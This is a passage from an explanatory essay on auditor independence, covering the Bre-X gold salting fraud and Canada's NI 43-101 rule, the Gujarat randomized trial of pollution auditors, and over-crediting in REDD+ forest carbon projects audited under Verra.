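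Kilborn's independence is debatable. The Northern Miner's commentary found no evidence of dishonesty, but noted that Kilborn had worked extensively for Bre-X and was presumably well placed to win the contract to develop the mine. It also accused Kilborn of copying Bre-X's numbers into spreadsheets without verifying them. A more careful firm might have noticed the mismatched databases, as Freeport did, and refused to continue. Process review would then have succeeded, because the suspicion would have come from how Bre-X handled its data rather than from a new calculation of the gold.

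Bre-X hired and paid Strathcona too, so who paid doesn't explain why one firm found the fraud and the other missed it. Strathcona was allowed to drill. By then Freeport's results were public and Bre-X had promised to publish the audit, which made it hard for the company to limit the work or hide a bad result.

Six holes may seem too few to condemn 889 million tonnes of rock, and they would have been far too few to measure a real deposit. But Strathcona was testing whether Bre-X's samples matched the ground they supposedly came from. Gold can be patchy, so a single empty twin hole proves little. Suppose that one twin in five would come up empty even in a genuine deposit. If the holes were independent, the chance of six empty ones would be

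0.2⁶ = 0.000064, or about 1 in 16,000

Neighbouring holes aren't fully independent, so the true chance would be higher, but Freeport's seven holes supported the same conclusion. Once the best-looking samples had failed, there was no reason to believe the grades Kilborn had interpolated from them.

Some investors had kept their shares, hoping the true figure was between Bre-X's estimate and Freeport's. Choosing a figure between two estimates can make sense when two engineers interpret the same genuine data differently, but at Busang it would have given weight to Bre-X's samples, which contained no information about the deposit.

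### How the samples were salted, and who could have noticed

Salting means adding gold to samples to make a deposit look rich. Business Standard's *Jungle Hideaway For Salting Operation* describes several signs of it at Busang. The gold was coarse and of a kind that didn't fit the local geology, and repeat assays didn't match. Strathcona suspected that the salting happened on the way to the laboratory, probably at Samarinda, a river port where Bre-X kept samples in a warehouse for weeks or months. The culprits knew the deposit's supposed geology well enough to add amounts of gold that made sense from hole to hole.

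The most visible warning sign was that Bre-X crushed its cores whole instead of keeping half. This is defensible where the gold is coarse and scattered, because a bigger sample gives a steadier result. But it meant nobody could later assay uncrushed rock from the original holes. John Felderhof, Bre-X's vice-chairman, had helped design the procedure and, in discussions with one of the directors, insisted on keeping it. After the collapse, The Northern Miner's editorial *One for the history books* called the failure to split cores a warning that people should have heeded.

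Some clues were in the gold itself. Consultants had described unusually large grains, and Colin Jones of Freeport joked that one description was the best ever written of alluvial gold, which is found in rivers. Bre-X's metallurgical consultants saw nothing odd in it. The erratic repeat assays were more ambiguous, because two scoops from one bag can differ a lot whether someone has stirred gold into the crushed rock or the gold is naturally coarse.

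The Ontario Securities Commission charged Felderhof with insider trading and misleading investors, but Judge Peter Hryn acquitted him in 2007. According to Metro US's *Ex-Bre-X geologist found not guilty*, the judge found that Felderhof had not missed any warning sign he should have seen. Hryn listed 18 reputable firms and professionals who had dealt with Busang, none of whom had raised an alarm.

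The Northern Miner's commentary ruled out half the names on that list. The laboratory's job was to measure gold, and the mineralogists' job was to describe the samples they received. Nobody had asked them to look for fraud, so their silence was weak evidence that there was none. The commentary was an opinion piece written after the fraud was known, and Farquharson's first answer shows that even an expert could find salting on this scale hard to believe. But the commentary's criticism doesn't rest only on hindsight, because Freeport had found the data unusable before it had any drilling results.

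### What National Instrument 43-101 requires

Canada's securities regulators responded in 2001 with National Instrument 43-101, a disclosure rule for mining companies. The law firm Cassels describes it as a product of the Bre-X scandal. The Ontario Securities Commission's *National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* contains the version that took effect in December 2005, the form for technical reports, and the regulators' guidance.

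A company's published estimate must come from the work of a "qualified person", an engineer or geoscientist who has at least five years' experience and belongs to a professional body with disciplinary powers. The company must state whether a qualified person verified the data, how they did so and what limitations applied. Verification means confirming that the data came from proper procedures, match the original source and are suitable to use. At least one qualified person responsible for the technical report must also visit the property, and under the guidance cannot send someone else instead.

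The technical report must also describe how the company prepared and split its samples, whether its own employees did any of this, and how it kept the samples secure. The qualified person must give an opinion on whether those arrangements were adequate. At Busang, this disclosure would probably have been the most useful requirement, because a public document signed by an engineer would have shown that the company was crushing whole cores. A site visit would have helped less, because the rigs and the rock were real and the salting probably took place downriver.

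The qualified person must be independent of the company when the company first reports a resource on an important property, and again if the total changes by 100% or more. The guidance normally treats shareholders as not independent, and always excludes employees and anyone who earned most of their income from the company over the previous three years. But the company still chooses the qualified person. Bre-X's last estimate had only 38% more rock and 57% more gold than Kilborn's study, so a Bre-X employee could have signed the report on that increase, unless something else, such as a share prospectus, required an independent person.

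The current text of the instrument, consolidated by the Ontario Securities Commission (2023), keeps all these provisions on verification, site visits and independence. It exempts established producers from most of the independence requirements. A company that owns only a royalty on a mine can skip the inspection and verification if it asked the operator for the data, didn't get them, and discloses this.

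The rule itself still doesn't require an estimator to drill a hole, take a sample or commission an assay. It lets a company publish unverified data as long as it explains why nobody has verified them. Companies must keep assay certificates and drill logs for seven years, but the rule has no such requirement for the core, which an auditor would need to repeat the assays. An estimator can therefore comply while relying on the company's word that the samples came from the drill hole. Readers can at least look up what the estimator checked, and a report that describes independent sampling deserves more confidence than one that describes only a comparison of certificates.

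The regulators proposed a replacement for the existing rule in June 2025. It would end the option of postponing a site visit, which is now available only for early-stage properties closed by bad weather, according to slides from MMSA (2025), a mining professionals' society. The regulators hadn't adopted the replacement by December 2025, and in May 2026 the Canadian Securities Administrators' *Proposed Amendments to National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* (2026) still proposed small changes to the existing rule.

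One part of the proposal could make technical reports less informative. As the law firm McMillan reads it in *CSA Proposes Changes To NI 43-101* (2025), reports could no longer describe limits on the estimator's ability to verify the data, and the estimator would have to take responsibility for all the data. A careful estimator would then have a strong reason to do more checks or leave out doubtful data. But if an estimator did neither, readers would no longer be able to learn from the report what went unchecked.

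## Gujarat: an experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Canadian mining companies still choose and pay the engineers who sign their estimates. As with oil reserves, comparing companies that chose their own auditors is a poor way to find out how much this matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, avoided this problem with an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. They randomly assigned 473 industrial plants to either the usual system, in which each plant hired its own pollution auditor, or a reformed one. The auditors measured present pollution, not forecasts, but the trial gives much cleaner evidence on auditor independence than a non-randomized comparison could.

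### How plants bought their audits

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit team visited each plant three times a year, for about a day each time, to sample its air and water pollution. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified the teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

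But the plants hired and paid the auditors, as companies do in financial accounting and developers do in carbon offset markets. A plant could shop around for a favourable report and make payment depend on getting one, so an audit firm could win business by being known as lenient. The prices suggest that many auditors skipped the measurements. Plants in the usual system paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but most were textile factories, where a proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees.

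The regulator didn't trust the audits enough to base strong sanctions on them, according to Greenstone (2013). Plants then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because nobody was using them. The court refused in 2010 and ordered the regulator not to let the data "collect dust in the archives" (Pande, 2016).

### What the researchers changed

The trial covered small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, during the audit years 2009 and 2010. The 240 control plants kept the usual system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.

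Staff from engineering colleges also re-tested a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-tests. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

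Towards the end of the second year, the colleges re-tested a sample of plants from each group to establish true emissions under both systems. They didn't warn the control plants' auditors or pass those results to the regulator. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 plants.

### Readings just under the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns suspended particles, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but 59% exceeded it when re-tested. Auditors reported readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% were in that range when re-tested.

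Invented readings are a better explanation for the cluster just under the limit than plants cleaning up only as far as the law required. If plants had done that, the re-tests should have clustered there too. An invented figure slightly below the limit passes without looking suspiciously good. Under the reformed system, auditors reported 39% of plants in this range, compared with 14% in the re-tests, so the reform reduced false reporting but did not end it.

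Little of the control group's gap is probably due to plants running their pollution controls properly only on audit days. Plants could have done this because auditors booked their visits in advance and the re-testers did not. But the reformed plants had at least as much reason to do it, and across all pollutants their auditors' pass rate was only about 5 percentage points higher than the re-testers', compared with 29 points in the control group.

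The reform changed how individual audit firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest ones. In 2010, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the whole trial, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to pass under the reformed system.

### What a pass was worth

The 29 points are a share of all readings. The likelihood ratio needs the share of violations that auditors passed, which is much higher. In the control group, 44.3% of the re-tested readings exceeded the limit, and auditors passed 28.8 points more readings than the re-testers:

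28.8 / 44.3 = 65% of violations passed

The table gives the same calculation for both systems. It assumes that auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit.

| All pollutants | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, by re-test | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, by auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Violations passed | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 7.1 |
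| Confidence after a pass, starting from 50% | 61% | 88% |

A pass was therefore weak evidence of compliance under the usual system and fairly strong evidence under the reformed one. For suspended particles alone, auditors in the usual system passed about 88% of violations. A compliant reading was about 1.1 times as likely to pass as a violation, so a pass would raise a reader's confidence in compliance from 50% to 53%.

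The ratio of 7.1 is probably too high, because it combines water and air readings, whose errors partly cancel. Under the reformed system, auditors passed about 11 percentage points more water readings than the re-testers did, but about 3 points fewer air readings. The air gap could be due to chance, but it reduces the combined gap and makes the auditors look more accurate than they were. For water alone, they passed about 24% of violations, which gives a ratio of 4.2, compared with 1.7 under the usual system. If auditors also wrongly failed some clean readings, the true ratios would be lower still. Under any of these assumptions, a pass would be much more informative under the reformed system.

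These figures cover only plants that submitted an audit. Each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group did not. Some had closed or were not eligible, but others chose to risk a penalty, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty control plants were not submitting audits. The regulator may have learned more from those plants' missing reports than it would have from passes.

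### Four changes at once

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant, because the reformed auditors were also better paid, faced re-tests and later earned more for accuracy. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they thought some would not work on their own. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no checks could still invent the readings. An auditor who faced re-tests but depended on the plant for next year's work would still have a reason to be lenient.

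The timing of accuracy pay gives some evidence of its effect. When accuracy pay began in 2010, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the control group, interrupting a downward trend. But the researchers introduced it for every reformed plant at once, so something else that changed at the new year could have contributed.

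Re-testing may also have improved reporting by itself. When the colleges began re-testing control plants, audit firms that had recently had a control plant re-tested started reporting more accurately at control plants, even though those plants still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. The trial is therefore good evidence for the whole package, but independence probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

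### Cleaner plants and the regulator's penalties

Plants under the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group in the final survey. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, reports this as a 28% reduction. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of it is due to a few very dirty control plants, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had records of violations and their other readings were also high.

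The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants polluted less, but few plants moved from breaking the law to obeying it.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with over 70% where they found one at more than ten times the limit. An honest audit therefore posed little risk to a plant slightly over the limit. Better evidence changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on it.

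In a second experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the same researchers doubled the rate at which the regulator inspected some plants and required it to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. According to an earlier version of the paper, the extra visits more than doubled a plant's chance of a citation but made the regulator no more likely to identify extreme polluters, the plants on which it imposed most of its costs.

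When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Using a model, Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The case for re-testing auditors at random still holds, because an auditor who can predict the re-tests can cheat everywhere else. But a regulator that wants to reduce pollution should send its inspectors where they are likely to find violations it will punish. That requires good information about which plants are dirty, and the researchers found that the regulator's information was poor.

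### What Gujarat adopted

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, which took three more years. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the trial's funders, reports that the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so officials can't steer a plant towards an auditor they favour. But by 2019 the regulator hadn't introduced on-site re-testing, and its officials only scrutinised the auditors' reports. None of them gave 3ie a reason. Possible explanations include a shortage of staff or money and the influence of existing auditors.

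Gujarat therefore adopted a version that the trial had not tested. Random assignment makes it harder for a plant to arrange a bribe, but without re-tests the auditor risks much less by accepting one. The trial's likelihood ratios shouldn't be applied to these later audits.

India is now setting up a national scheme. The rules issued by its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) call for random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. They also let auditors take work directly from a project's owner, without explaining how this fits with random assignment. They give auditors a right to enter a site and take samples only when a government body assigns the audit. In late May 2026 the National Productivity Council, which the ministry had put in charge of auditors two months earlier, said that application forms for auditors would be available soon.

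### Applying the reforms to forecasts

Re-testing is the hardest part of the Gujarat system to apply to forecasts. The colleges typically checked a pollution reading ten days after the auditor took it, soon enough to affect the auditor's pay. Nobody can check a ten-year timber forecast that quickly. The sponsor of an audit could withhold part of the fee until the first years' results arrive, but an auditor may not accept those terms, and early results are weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy in later years.

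A sponsor could re-test the auditor's evidence straight away. For example, a second crew could re-measure a random fifth of the field plots that a forest auditor claims to have visited. This would catch an auditor who had invented measurements, but not one who had accepted an inflated growth rate.

Paying auditors for accuracy is also riskier when their work requires more judgement. Honest technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest engineers can differ by 10% on an oil field's reserves. If auditors' pay depends on agreeing with a second engineer, they may learn to predict that engineer's opinion instead of forming their own.

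The Gujarat reforms would have been more useful at Shell than at Bre-X. Shell's auditor could see the problem but answered to the managers he was auditing. Random assignment would not have helped at Bre-X, because any firm would have started from the same salted samples.

The Gujarat trial gives readers a reason to discount Brack's repeated passes in Tasmania, since the forest agency engaged him, but it doesn't show how large the discount should be. As a professor who publishes specific criticisms under his own name, Brack has more to lose than a firm that sells audits for less than they cost to carry out. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may keep auditors more honest in markets with only a few firms, but recent American experience makes them doubt that it is enough without a regulator.

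Somebody also has to run the central pool. In Gujarat the researchers ran it with money they had raised for the study, and they had no stake in whether a plant passed. Where the forecaster is a government agency, as in forestry, a pool run by the same government could leave the auditor dependent on the agency it audits.

Auditors of forecasts may also need longer assignments, since learning a company's fields or a forest's models can take months. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where the client's business is hard to learn. Longer assignments would also give the auditor and the client more time to start colluding. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the re-testers began colluding with the auditors.

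## Forest carbon credits: audited predictions of deforestation

A developer who protects a tropical forest earns carbon credits based on a forecast of how much forest would have been lost without the project. No later measurement can show the true amount, whereas in Gujarat engineers could check an audit by sampling the same chimney soon after the auditor. Outside auditors still approved the forecasts. Researchers who compared 44 of these projects with similar forests elsewhere estimated that the projects had together claimed almost eleven times as much avoided deforestation as they had achieved.

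### How a baseline becomes credits

The projects are called REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. Developers pay for work such as patrols and support for less destructive farming, then sell credits to companies that want to offset their emissions. Each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide.

The baseline is the developer's forecast of how much forest would disappear without the project. As West, Börner and colleagues (2020), in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, describe the calculation, the developer subtracts the emissions observed in the project area and those from leakage, which is clearing that the project has merely pushed elsewhere. If every hectare holds the same amount of carbon, this comes to

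credits = (predicted loss − observed loss − leakage) × tonnes of CO₂ per hectare

Suppose a developer predicts a loss of 1,000 hectares, the observed loss is 400 hectares, and leakage is 100 hectares. At 500 tonnes per hectare, the project earns 250,000 credits. If the developer had predicted a loss of 2,000 hectares, the project would earn 750,000. Doubling the forecast triples the credits because the observed loss and leakage stay the same.

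Smaller errors in the baseline also cause proportionally larger errors in the credits. Raising the baseline from 1,000 to 1,100 hectares, a 10% increase, adds 20% to the credits. If only 600 hectares would have been cleared without the project, it should have received 50,000 credits. With a baseline of 1,000 hectares, which is two-thirds too high, it received five times that number.

### What the auditors check

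Most of the evidence concerns Verra, the largest registry of voluntary carbon credits. It had issued more than 1.3 billion credits by mid-2025, according to *Beyond the Headlines*, Verra's reply to its critics. A developer picks one of Verra's approved methods, writes a project description that includes the baseline, and hires and pays an accredited auditor, which Verra calls a validation and verification body. At validation, the auditor checks the project's design against the rules. Once the project is running, an auditor verifies its results every one to five years. Verra's staff review each audit before issuing any credits.

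Developers usually fix the baseline for ten years, so verification during that time mainly checks the other terms in the credit calculation. Auditors' main chance to catch a bad forecast is during validation, when they mostly review the process used to produce it.

Under the older methods, developers had to choose a "reference area" outside the project, measure how fast it had lost forest, and use that rate to predict the loss inside the project. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, summarise the four methods that the 44 projects in their study used.

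| Method | Required similarity of reference area to project | Ways to predict the loss | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VM0006 | Exposure to causes of deforestation within ±10% of the project's range | Regression or past average | 11 |
| VM0007 | Within ±20% | Linear or non-linear regression, past average, or population growth | 15 |
| VM0009 | No set requirement | Logistic regression | 3 |
| VM0015 | Within ±10% | Linear or non-linear regression, past average, or simulation | 15 |

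Even the tighter rules allowed reference areas that differed considerably from the project. Two areas can cover nearly the same range of travel times from the nearest town even if most of one is close to the town and most of the other is remote. Project 958 in Peru was right next to its reference area, but the average travel time was about 14 hours for the reference area and 25 for the project. The reference area was 78% forest at the start of its measurement period, and the project area was 95% forest when the project began. Among the 17 projects that published a map of their reference area, the reference areas were generally easier to reach than the projects and had already lost more of their forest, which are both signs of a higher risk of deforestation.

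The forecast also depends on the choice of formula. Suppose a reference area lost 1% of its forest a year in one period, 1.5% in the next and 2.5% in the last. The past average is about 1.7% a year, while a straight line through the three figures predicts about 3.2% for the next period. VM0007 and VM0015 allowed both approaches. If the government then starts enforcing its forest laws and the true rate without the project would have been 1%, the straight-line forecast is more than three times the true rate. An auditor who checks the satellite images, the reference area and the regression will still find that the developer did everything correctly, and will accurately certify compliance.

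A compliance audit is therefore informative about accuracy only to the extent that the method rules out bad forecasts. If the method allows both sound and inflated baselines, an honest auditor will pass both, and the likelihood ratio of a pass will be close to 1. Developers could also pick a favorable method, as other companies can pick a favorable auditor. Swinfield and colleagues found that most projects used a method that greatly overstated their results when another approved method, or the same one with different settings, could have given a more credible figure. For four projects, the method VM0006 gave estimates not significantly different from the researchers' own.

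Verra says the auditors' job is "not to invent the rules" but to determine whether a project has credibly followed them. REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* reports that the auditors' trade association takes the same view and says the registry is responsible for issuing credits. This division of labour is reasonable, but buyers who treat the audit as proof of a real climate benefit are relying on it for something the auditors did not claim to check.

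Verra's *VCS Standard* (2025) requires estimates to be "accurate and conservative". Applied strictly, this requirement would let an auditor reject an implausible baseline even if other rules permit it. An auditor must object, for instance, if a developer uses a national average without showing that it is accurate and conservative for the site. Similar instructions existed before, though, and did not prevent the errors that researchers later found.

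### Projects compared with similar forests

West and colleagues (2020) tested 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon. For each one, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of rural properties outside the project that had previously lost forest at much the same rate. They used later forest loss on those properties to estimate how much forest the project area would have lost without the project.

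In a simple example, property A loses 1% of its forest a year before a project starts, property B loses 3%, and the project area loses 2%, the same as an equal mix of A and B. After the project starts, A loses 0.5% a year and B loses 1.5%. The mix therefore loses 1%, which is the estimate of what the project area would have lost without the project. If the project area actually loses 0.8%, the project has avoided a loss of 0.2% a year. A baseline that continues the old 2% rate would credit it with 1.2%, six times as much.

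Something like this happened in Brazil, where deforestation fell sharply between 2004 and 2012 after the government acted against it. Only four of the 12 projects had consistently less deforestation than their synthetic controls. As a placebo test, the researchers ran the same comparison on areas with no project. Only one project, Maísa, had a reduction larger than the placebo tests would produce by chance, and even there nearly 40% of the credits appeared unjustified. Eleven of the 12 baselines were higher than the deforestation in the synthetic control. The exception was Suruí, the only project whose developers had used a model of local land use instead of past trends. However, its control was one of two that had matched poorly before the project began.

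The Brazilian result could have been bad luck, since few developers would have predicted such a successful national policy. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) examined 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries, none of them countries with a comparable nationwide fall in deforestation. It excluded sites that couldn't be matched well to controls, which left 26. Six of these showed some evidence of reduced deforestation, and half of the sites in Peru did significantly better than their controls. For 18 projects with enough data, the developers' forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. The study's preprint estimates that 5.5 million of those, about 6%, represented real reductions.

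West and colleagues suggest three causes: honest mistakes about future threats, the ten-year life of a baseline, and deliberate inflation. They don't say how much each contributed. All three would produce the same gap, so the size of an error isn't evidence of dishonesty.

Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, found better results for the projects. They divided 40 projects in nine countries into squares of forest about 30 metres across, and paired a sample of these with squares elsewhere in the same country that had similar slopes, elevations and distances from towns and recent clearings. Over five years, deforestation in the projects was on average 47% lower than in the matched squares. But the matched squares were losing little forest, so the reduction was only 0.22% of the forest a year. In total the projects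 saved about 67,000 hectares, or 0.8% of their area.

Those figures show how a project can reduce deforestation and still sell too many credits. Halving deforestation doesn't save much forest where the threat was small. Seven projects in countries with high deforestation covered about a fifth of the total area but accounted for 74% of the forest saved.

Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations, including these three. They found that 36 of 44 projects had reduced deforestation, 12 of them by a statistically significant amount, but the certified claims added up to 10.7 times the researchers' estimates (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). Much of the excess came from the nine projects that issued the most credits, and the ratio for the rest was about 4. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, had claimed less than they achieved. A single ratio for the whole market would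 therefore mislead a buyer about most individual projects.

The six evaluations are only partly independent of each other. West and Guizar-Coutiño are co-authors of the synthesis, and three of the six evaluations used the same forest map. Still, the groups used different matching methods, and all found substantial over-crediting.

For the 17 projects with mapped reference areas, Swinfield and colleagues also tried to divide the excess among its causes. They attributed about 57% to badly matched reference areas and about 78% to the prediction formulas. These add up to more than 100% because a third factor partly offset them. The developers' maps seem to have detected less deforestation than the researchers' map. The split is very uncertain. Project documents didn't report how much forest the reference areas had lost, so the researchers had to infer it, as would an outsider auditing the baseline.

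### Objections to the comparison areas

Verra says that other experts have discredited the 2023 study, and it published a technical review of the research. One of Verra's complaints in the review is that journalists who used Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues' results compared the forest saved with developers' early predictions. Verra says that these predictions are often too optimistic and that it issues credits only for reductions delivered later.

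The complaint is partly right. In the 2020 study, the developers' forecasts implied up to 24.8 million credits by 2017, but only 5.4 million had reached the market. The gap was much smaller in the 2023 study, whose 18 projects had issued 62 million credits by November 2021. The researchers could support 5.5 million credits, which is about 9% of those issued and 6% of those forecast. The two newest evaluations don't have this problem because they use the avoided deforestation that auditors had certified. Even a "delivered" reduction is a baseline minus an observed loss, so waiting to observe the loss does not correct an error in the baseline.

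Another objection is that the global forest maps researchers use might miss clearing that developers' local maps detect. Missing it in the comparison areas would make the threat look too small. Inside 36 projects, however, Swinfield and colleagues found a higher median rate of loss on the European Union map they used (0.26% a year) than in the certified documents (0.17%). The difference was no longer significant with a broader definition of forest. They couldn't make the same check in the reference areas, but there is no obvious reason why a map would perform well inside a project and badly outside it.

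The most serious objection is that comparison areas can lack the local threats that the project area faced. A project may exist because loggers were about to move in or because ownership of the land was in dispute, and neither fact appears on a satellite image. The comparison forest would then be at less risk than the project forest had been, and researchers would underestimate what the project achieved.

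Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, examined how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the over-crediting. They re-analysed 36 projects, 23 of which had certified figures to compare. Those 23 had claimed about 123,000 hectares of avoided deforestation, 3.9 times the 32,000 hectares estimated in the re-analysis. Two projects made up about half of the claimed area, and five of the 23 had claimed less than the re-analysis estimated.

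The researchers used accessibility, the travel time to the nearest town, as a benchmark for hidden bias because, of everything they could measure, it was most strongly associated with where projects are and how much forest is lost. If a hidden factor of equal strength had biased the results against the projects, the corrected estimates would match or exceed the claims of 10 of the 23 projects, including the five that had claimed too little. That number would rise to 15 with a factor twice as strong and 17 with one three times as strong.

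Nobody has identified a hidden factor that powerful, so the objection is unlikely to explain the overall excess, though it could hold for some projects. A buyer can be confident that credits of this kind were overstated as a group, but much less confident about how much any one project overstated its credits.

### A forecast that no outcome can score

A carbon baseline predicts how much forest would be lost without a project, so it can't be checked against the outcome once the project goes ahead. A timber forecast can be checked, because after a Tasmanian crew fells a coupe, the forester can compare the timber on the trucks with the forecast. If a carbon developer predicts a loss of 1,000 hectares and satellites show a loss of 400, the project may have saved 600 hectares, or nobody may ever have intended to clear them. The satellite images would be the same in both cases, so even a perfect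 measurement of the actual loss wouldn't show a verifier whether the prediction was right.

A forest carbon project looks successful if its baseline overstates how much deforestation would have happened without it, whereas an inflated timber or oil forecast eventually leads to an embarrassing shortfall. The safer the forest was to begin with, the more impressive the project's result appears, so a developer looking for easy credits would do best to protect land that no one wants.

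Comparison areas only partly solve the problem, because they produce another estimate. For the same 12 Brazilian projects, West and colleagues found consistently lower deforestation at four, while Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found some avoided deforestation at 11. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two teams chose comparison land and calculated effects.

People can score the method used to make a prediction. West and colleagues tested their synthetic controls by withholding data from the last few years before each project began and checking whether the controls could reproduce deforestation in those years, which they did reasonably well for 10 of the 12 projects. An auditor could also apply a developer's formula to a dozen comparable forests without projects and compare each prediction with what happened there. A formula that predicted twice the real loss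 in most of them would deserve no trust in a forest with a project, where its prediction can't be tested. None of the older methods' rules in the table above requires such a trial.

### The case against relying on auditors

Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue in *Flawed third-party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets* that auditing can't guarantee the integrity of credits as long as developers choose and pay the auditor. Giles is a former senior official of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Coglianese is a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. They point out that almost everyone in the market gains when more credits are issued. Developers have more to sell, most registries rely on fees from issuing credits, and auditors compete for developers' business. An auditor who rejected as many credits as researchers have found to be unjustified would probably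 go out of business.

Auditing these credits also involves more discretion than the phrase "following the rules" suggests. Giles counted over 100 judgements in a single audit, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). In one case, an auditor accepted a fire risk rating of zero for a forest where they had seen unattended fires. Verra uses such ratings to decide how many credits a project must set aside against future losses. A better method for setting baselines wouldn't have corrected that rating.

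The paper's own data are less persuasive. The paper examines 95 Verra projects in forestry, rice growing and cookstoves that the registry or researchers had already found to be over-credited, and identifies their auditors. Of the 33 auditors Verra had approved at the end of 2024, 21 had worked on at least one of these projects. The paper concludes that the fault lies in the system and not with a few bad firms. But the projects had gone through 305 audits, shared among so few firms that most of the busy auditors would appear on the list whatever the cause. The count also can't distinguish lenient auditors from honest ones who applied lenient methods.

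Verra replied that the 95 projects were less than 4% of its total and that four auditors had handled most of the faulty validations. But Giles and Coglianese had picked known failures, so their sample doesn't show how common failure is among the other projects. The four auditors did worse than others only if their share of the faulty validations was larger than their share of all validations, and Verra's reply doesn't give their share of all validations.

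Verra also argued that the audited party pays in almost every industry, and that projects vary too much for a standard fee. It relies instead on accreditation, staff reviews and, since 2024, a scorecard for auditors. It suspended four auditors over 37 rice projects. Similar safeguards were not enough in Gujarat, but auditors there could compare an instrument reading with a legal limit. If Verra assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, they would probably be stricter about fire risk, but they would still have to approve a baseline that complied with a loose method.

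Coglianese and Giles wrote that "no quantitative measurement can demonstrate that a project is additional or permanent," as quoted in Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets*. A project is additional if its benefits would not have occurred without it. Their claim is too strong for additionality, because the studies of comparison areas do measure it, though with a wide margin of error. The same article quotes a critic who says that buyers now have ratings that grade each project's risk on a scale, which at least give more detail than a pass or fail.

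### VM0048 and crediting after the fact

Verra's main reform for forests is a new method, VM0048, released in 2023. Data providers with no direct financial stake in the number of credits calculate the average annual deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, over the previous five or six years. The forecast is based on this average. Developers no longer choose a reference area, which was a major source of bias, and they have much less freedom to pick a convenient formula. Swinfield and colleagues consider the new method a substantial improvement.

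VM0048 still requires prediction. Deforestation in jurisdictions without projects has differed from this sort of forecast by as much as 100%, because roads, laws, trade and weather change. In the Brazilian case, an official average from before 2004 would also have been too high. A project inside a jurisdiction can still use a baseline from a spatial model, and Swinfield and colleagues blame this kind of advance modelling for much of the earlier excess.

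Forecast errors that cancel on average can still bias the credits issued if developers choose where to work. For example, suppose ten provinces each lost 1,000 hectares a year in the reference period, and that rate is the forecast for the next period. Without any projects, five would lose 1,200 hectares a year and five would lose 800. The errors cancel if all ten join the scheme, but if only the five with falling losses join, each earns credit for 200 hectares a year without doing anything. Developers with good local knowledge may well predict where losses will fall, and an auditor who checks only the average error across all ten provinces won't detect the bias.

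When Verra answered its critics in July 2025, no project under VM0048 had yet completed registration, so the new methods had no track record. Giles and Coglianese accept that these methods may improve the credits but note that developers still hire the auditors.

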